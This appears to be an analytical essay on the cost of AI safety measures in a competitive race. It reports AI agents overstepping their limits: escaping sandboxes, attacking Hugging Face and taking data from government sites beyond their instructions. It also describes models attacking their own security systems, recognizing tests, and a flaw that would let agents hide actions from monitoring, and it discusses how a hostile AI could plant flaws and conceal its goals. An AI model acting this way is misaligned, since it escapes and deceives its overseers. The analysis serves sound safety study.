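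A developer can avoid much of this problem by restricting access. Gooen compares this to companies that let only a few trusted employees use the bank account directly and make everyone else submit requests. A developer could likewise give only the safe agent the password for a database or permission to start a large training run. Ordinary agents then can't take these actions, so no classifier has to recognize them. The developer still has to decide in advance which permissions are dangerous, and ordinary agents lose time waiting for approval.

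### Harm through ordinary tasks

If failures are accidents, most of the danger may come from a few important tasks. But an agent with its own goals can choose where to cause harm, and it will prefer tasks that nobody checks closely. While writing routine software, it could add a flaw that later gives it access to the database. It could also write a misleading report that the safe agent relies on.

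Even if 99 percent of the accident risk comes from critical tasks, a hostile system can still use all the others. To prevent this, the safe agent would have to check everything that feeds into a critical task, which could raise f well above 0.1 percent. Gooen accepts that his proposal fails if risk is too widely spread, but he does not expect it to be if developers make a reasonable effort. His expectation is plausible for accidents, but for a hostile system it depends on whether the access restrictions isolate the critical work.

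Small harms can also add up. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage if people don't understand the combined effect of those pieces. No single task would look critical, so a developer using Gooen's method would send none of them to the safe agent.

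### Research systems without customers

Leike also argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a performance tax matters less for an AI system that does alignment research than for a commercial product, because the research system has no customers to lose. If the research would normally take 1 percent as much computation as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise this to 11 percent, which many developers could afford.

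This assumes that each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If the tax also rises with each generation, the costs compound. Researchers might instead find one solution that works for all later systems, and humanity would then only need to raise enough money in time to pay for it. Leike thought even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the amounts involved.

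But research systems still have a deadline. Leike notes that if alignment research falls behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which is hard to coordinate. The deadline comes sooner if rivals use AI to automate capability research. If AI makes a trailing rival's research five times faster, a lead of seven weeks shrinks to ten days. An alignment project that takes a month would then be too slow, even if it needed almost no computation. A large performance tax can also slow a developer with a fixed number of processors.

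### The required tax at each level of capability

A developer could vary the tax over time instead of by task. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how much safety a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. He measures safety and capability by the total spent on each so far. A safety tax function gives the required tax, which is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, at every level of capability.

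Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as error-correcting codes, which remove errors from a signal with little overhead. Others continue, as in computer security, where new technology keeps creating new weaknesses. Most technologies probably have both kinds of problem. Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, peak while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, and settle at a long-run level once there is little left to discover.

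These invented figures illustrate such a function:

| Stage | Capability spending so far | Safety spending needed so far | Required tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Before the peak | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| At the peak | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Much later | 2,000 | 140 | 7% |

Just before the peak, the developer has to spend 95 units on safety while it spends 100 on capability. The next 1,800 units of capability spending require only 40 more for safety. A method like this could meet Christiano's criterion in the long run and still cost too much at the peak.

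Cotton-Barratt names four features of the safety tax that determine how hard it is to coordinate on enough safety. He guesses that the height of the tax's peak matters most, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and the tax's long-run level. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to accept, while safety spending of 1,000 times capability spending would require very serious coordination.

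In a close race, the length of a slowdown from safety work may matter as much as its peak severity. A developer with a seven-week lead would still be ahead after stopping capability work for one month. Diverting 20 percent of its capability work to safety for two years would set it back almost five months, and it would lose the lead.

The required tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Cotton-Barratt thinks the spending needed for different levels of risk may vary widely for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Competitors can therefore disagree greatly about the tax they need to pay at the same level of capability, and the most optimistic one will probably spend the least.

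### Why the peak may come after human-level AI

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as good as people at research and strategy would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe, because they would find it hard to build up their own power or secretly run a large AI laboratory. They might try to influence an existing laboratory from within, but its staff could look for signs of this.

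By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, he expects less capable systems to have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. People should also understand the dangers better by then, which would make coordination easier. Before then, there is a period when AI is already dangerous but may be much better at some kinds of research than others. Progress in capability research is easier to measure than progress in alignment research, so AI may automate capability research first.

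Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this account. One commenter, Will Aldred, gave a superintelligent system only a 30 to 40 percent chance of having good philosophical judgement by default, even if it did what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can test yet. If AI doesn't develop even this skill, the required tax could stay high for much longer.

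### Average-case methods first, worst-case methods later

If Cotton-Barratt is right, developers in a gradual race may need only average-case methods at first, and worst-case-robust methods only near the peak. This would limit the large loss of competitiveness to part of the race. Recent experience gives this some support. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that simple changes to training greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests. But he calls current work "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models are better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

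AI may also change the competitive disadvantage of these methods before the peak arrives. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up capability research and another in which it improves safety. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can help greatly with safety but can't yet disempower humanity. A pause at that stage would be more useful than an earlier one, because AI could do much of the safety work during it. AI could also help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, which would make a large competitive disadvantage easier to bear.

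However, Carlsmith warns against relying on a late pause. Practicing restraint earlier might make it easier for developers and governments later. A plan to race to the edge of disaster and then stop also raises doubts about whether anyone will stop in time.

There is some evidence that AI can already make safety research cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. On all seven problems for which people also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

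The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. All ten problems also had benchmarks that could measure success. The longer paper on the experiments, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

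*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is of this kind. Developers can't safely give an AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they have to infer this from indirect evidence, which humans may systematically misjudge. If agents learn to satisfy human reviewers, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

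AI will therefore probably reduce the cost of capability research and average-case methods before that of most worst-case-robust methods. Formal proofs may be an exception, because a program can check them. Leike is more hopeful. He argues that people only need to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, whose work they can still check, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He also says that Anthropic has made little progress in training models on hard tasks without clear answers.

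A developer can postpone using a worst-case-robust method, but not the research that makes it possible. The work on seL4, for example, took more than four years. If work on such methods begins only at the peak, they may be ready too late even if every developer is willing to accept the competitive disadvantage of using them.

### When developers can learn from failures

*Low stakes alignment* defines when average-case methods are enough. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can retrain a system on its mistakes before they cause serious damage. Rare inputs are then not a special problem, because the system may do badly on something new for a while but improves with retraining.

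Let h be the most harm one decision can do, L the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, below a constant times

h × L × √T

The average loss per decision over T decisions is then at most a constant times hL/√T. If the constant is 1 and L is 100, the average loss is at most 1 percent of h after 100 million decisions and 0.1 percent after 10 billion. But if one decision can cause a catastrophe, h is so large that this limit is useless.

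Researchers have proved such limits only for simpler learning problems, and Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. His argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. One later commenter thought current techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, but that conclusion seems premature for decisions people can't evaluate.

A race can also raise the stakes gradually. If retraining takes a week and agents start making ten times as many decisions per week, L rises tenfold. The system then needs 100 times as many decisions to reach the same limit on average loss, which takes ten times as long. As developers give agents more responsibility, h rises too.

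OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which learning from failures worked. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added tests, improved its monitoring, and restored limited access. This approach worked because staff noticed the failures while they could still correct them.

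### Failures without warning

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that developers may lose this ability without noticing. In its example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so customers still have the same problems. RLHF can have a similar effect, because it removes the failures that human raters notice and leaves those they miss. The average-case methods used early in a race may therefore hide the signs that developers need stronger ones.

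Developers may also not know what to test for. If an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator, tests may confirm that it produces power without revealing that someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Other harms appear too slowly for tests to detect, as with leaded petrol, where laboratory tests could not show the effects on a whole population over decades.

A hostile AI system is the least likely to give developers warning that average-case methods are no longer enough. It has good reason to behave well while developers can still retrain it, so its first visible failure may be one that nobody can reverse. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that average-case methods are still enough.

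Researchers can look for hidden problems before they cause harm, for example by studying a model's internal activity. Leike reports that Anthropic used such methods to check whether its models behaved well only because they recognized tests. Anthropic found that one dataset made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests, and removed that dataset. The final model recognized tests less often and was less misaligned, which suggests that test recognition did not explain most of the improvement. But Leike expects many current approaches to work less well once models act in ways that people can't understand, which is also when Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to be highest.

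## The delays developers accepted and refused in 2026

No experiment has measured how much competitiveness a frontier developer will give up for safety. The closest evidence is what developers did in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and other developers paused or postponed some of their work. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause.

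### Anthropic's conditional promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead makes delays depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment to meet this standard, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
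- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, Anthropic will at least match their reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

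The policy therefore requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its serious rivals are already careful. In a gradual race where at least one close competitor is careless, it requires no delay. This resembles the 2013 race model's result that the size of the lead limits how much a leader will give up for safety.

Anthropic's stated reason also resembles the argument against uncompetitive methods. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic also benefits commercially from not having to pause, so its reasoning is weak evidence that a pause would make the world less safe.

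Anthropic kept the safeguards that, by its own account, it had introduced "at reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026). It still promises to maintain filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. In the same announcement of its new policy, it said that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Its example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. The research organization RAND considers that standard currently unachievable.

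The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Even before the change, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

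They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching it would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. A high alignment tax can therefore distort how a developer assesses the danger as well as how it responds.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but the clarification does not commit the company to pausing.

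### OpenAI's first pause

Two events led to OpenAI's first pause. In July, its agents broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

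OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that immediately after the attack the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a limited and more secure way to execute code, then decided task by task what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

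Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it planned to release the model soon with restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

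The new safeguards also require resources to keep running. OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages, like Anthropic's filters. OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computation it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI also says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

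For a few days, OpenAI was pausing while its closest rival, Anthropic, said that it did not need to if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but OpenAI still kept its largest run on hold for another ten days after announcing the pause.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost several senior safety staff. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* argues that OpenAI's spending and market position gave it a strong incentive to keep releasing products.

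After its own incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It therefore accepted delays to some of the training of its most capable models, though it refused to stop work on them.

### The September pause and the shelved release

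OpenAI's next pause followed a smaller failure in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models.

The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found developer keys for a Department of Education service but collected only public data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident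 in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which would put the start of the pause on 20 September, before the disclosures about government websites. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions.

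OpenAI's rivals continued to launch models during those 11 days. Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and 9to5Google reported a new Gemini model on 30 September (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Both models must have been nearly ready before OpenAI stopped, so their launches do not show that rivals sped up to exploit the pause.

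OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a model may cost more than a short training pause, since the developer has already paid to train it. But customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold this one.

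Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In effect, he was arguing that developers would accept such delays without an agreement.

### What the developers paid for

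OpenAI stopped important training runs twice in three months and accepted a continuing overhead of about a fifth on some of its work, although competitors could overtake it within weeks. These decisions contradict the simplest version of the argument, in which a developer in a close race refuses any delay or overhead that its rivals do not share.

But developers accepted these delays for isolation, monitoring, further alignment training and repairs to known flaws, not for a worst-case-robust method. Some of these safeguards treat the AI system itself as a possible attacker, unlike filters against human users. For instance, OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet. Such controls limit what a hostile AI system can do, but they don't prove that it cannot escape or provide any assurance about its goals.

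Independent tests support this distinction. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI's own attack exercise found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing, but a more capable agent might still find a difficult one.

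The evidence about Astra's behaviour is also mostly average-case. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These are large improvements, but only in the situations OpenAI tested.

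Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said in eWeek that OpenAI's August measures, if implemented well, were "probably enough" to stop current agents from causing harm. He thought the harder question was whether OpenAI could keep up as capabilities increase.

The timing of the pauses also limits what they show about robust methods. OpenAI could point to a real attack, identify the weaknesses behind it and resume once it had repaired them. A developer that adopts a worst-case-robust method has to accept delay before any failure, and may never learn whether the method prevented one. An open-ended research project is much harder to fit into a pause than a set of repairs.

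### Converting delay into lost ground

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough way to convert these delays into lost capability. According to Epoch's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier, in August 2025. The table converts each delay at 14.5 points a year and compares it with seven weeks, the median time that a leading model stayed at the top of the index.

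| Delay | Length | Index points | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.6 | 29% |
| September pause | 11 days | 0.4 | 22% |
| Hold on the largest run | 4 to 6 weeks | 1.1 to 1.7 | 57 to 86% |

The length of the last delay is an estimate. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after news of the Hugging Face attack, and the large run restarted on 28 August. If the hold on that run also began in the second half of July, it lasted four to six weeks. It probably overlapped with the two-week pause, so adding the two would count some of the time twice.

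The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, or about one index point. A developer with a typical seven-week lead could have accepted both and stayed ahead if each day of pause set it back by no more than a day of progress.

Each day of a pause may have set OpenAI back by more or less than a day of progress. The loss was smaller to the extent that researchers kept working on data, smaller runs and other projects, and larger if engineers had to rebuild their tools before training could resume at full speed. OpenAI reports substantial delays of this latter kind, so the length of a pause may understate the total delay.

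The index is also an imperfect measure, because its growth rate describes the best models from all companies, not one laboratory's progress. A single reinforcement learning run may matter far more than its length suggests. A pause before a release can lose a company customers without lowering the model's eventual score. The seven-week figure is only a rough proxy for a lead. Anthropic also paused some training, which reduced OpenAI's relative loss by an unknown amount.

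Permanent overheads may eventually slow developers more than the pauses, even if they sound moderate and are much less conspicuous. With a fixed number of processors, a monitoring overhead of 20 percent reduces the monitored work by about 17 percent. A developer would lose almost nine weeks of progress a year, or about 2.4 index points, if all its progress depended on such work and slowed in proportion. That is much longer than a two-week pause, but it is an extreme case, since OpenAI monitors only some of its computation and can buy more processors.

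### Comparison with earlier forecasts

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI alignment company Conjecture, Paul Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical scenario where AI turns out badly. He thought longer delays would be difficult for institutional and political reasons.

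Alfour accepted that such delays were plausible, partly because the leading laboratories were already concerned about the risks. But he expected alignment to receive only 1 to 5 percent of investment, and he worried more that the money would not produce useful research. He thought funders would struggle to recognize good work, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish alignment spending from public relations after an accident.

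The two OpenAI pauses total less than a third of the shortest delay Christiano predicted. His forecast could still be right, because it covered the whole period before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and he did not specify how much of the delay would occur by 2026. OpenAI also expects further pauses. However, a pause in some training at one company may delay the whole industry by much less than the length of the pause.

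The investment forecasts are harder to check. OpenAI's 20 percent is an overhead on monitored inference, not a share of total investment. If monitored inference used a quarter of the company's computation, monitoring would add about 5 percent to the total. It is also debatable whether monitoring counts as alignment spending, because it makes misbehaviour easier to stop without giving the system better goals. Christiano suspected that he and Alfour disagreed largely about what to count, and that Alfour would exclude much of the work Christiano considered useful.

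The year's events fit Christiano's expectations about warnings more clearly. He predicted that developers would see alarming behaviour before a catastrophe and that the leading companies would find it compelling. Alfour doubted this, because an AI system with hostile goals would not reveal them in the real world until it thought it could succeed. The 2026 incidents show that developers respond to failures they notice, but this does not resolve Alfour's objection, which is about systems that avoid giving a warning.

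### Attempts to make rivals pay together

Developers also tried to reduce the competitive disadvantage by asking rivals to slow down with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. A company can bring in evaluators on its own without falling far behind, but slowing down puts it at much less of a disadvantage if everyone else slows down too.

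An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already called for restraint. According to Axios, the frontier companies joined forces to sign it and all settled on the milder term "pacing." Axios also notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. That definition suits research whose duration nobody can predict, but makes it harder for competitors to check whether a developer has waited long enough.

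On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force. Trump had also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but Condon quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The same reasoning discourages a company from giving up its lead.

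Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among laws that have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund report that California's law also requires quarterly reports on these risks, and that the European code of practice calls for similar safety reports. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

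Duties to publish a framework and report risks make every company they cover bear the cost of risk assessment. They also make it easier to see which developers take fewer precautions. But a developer can meet these duties without adopting a worst-case-robust method, so they do little to offset the disadvantage of being the only developer to use one.

Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers and for countries to harmonize their standards. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did, though they acknowledge that the political climate is difficult.
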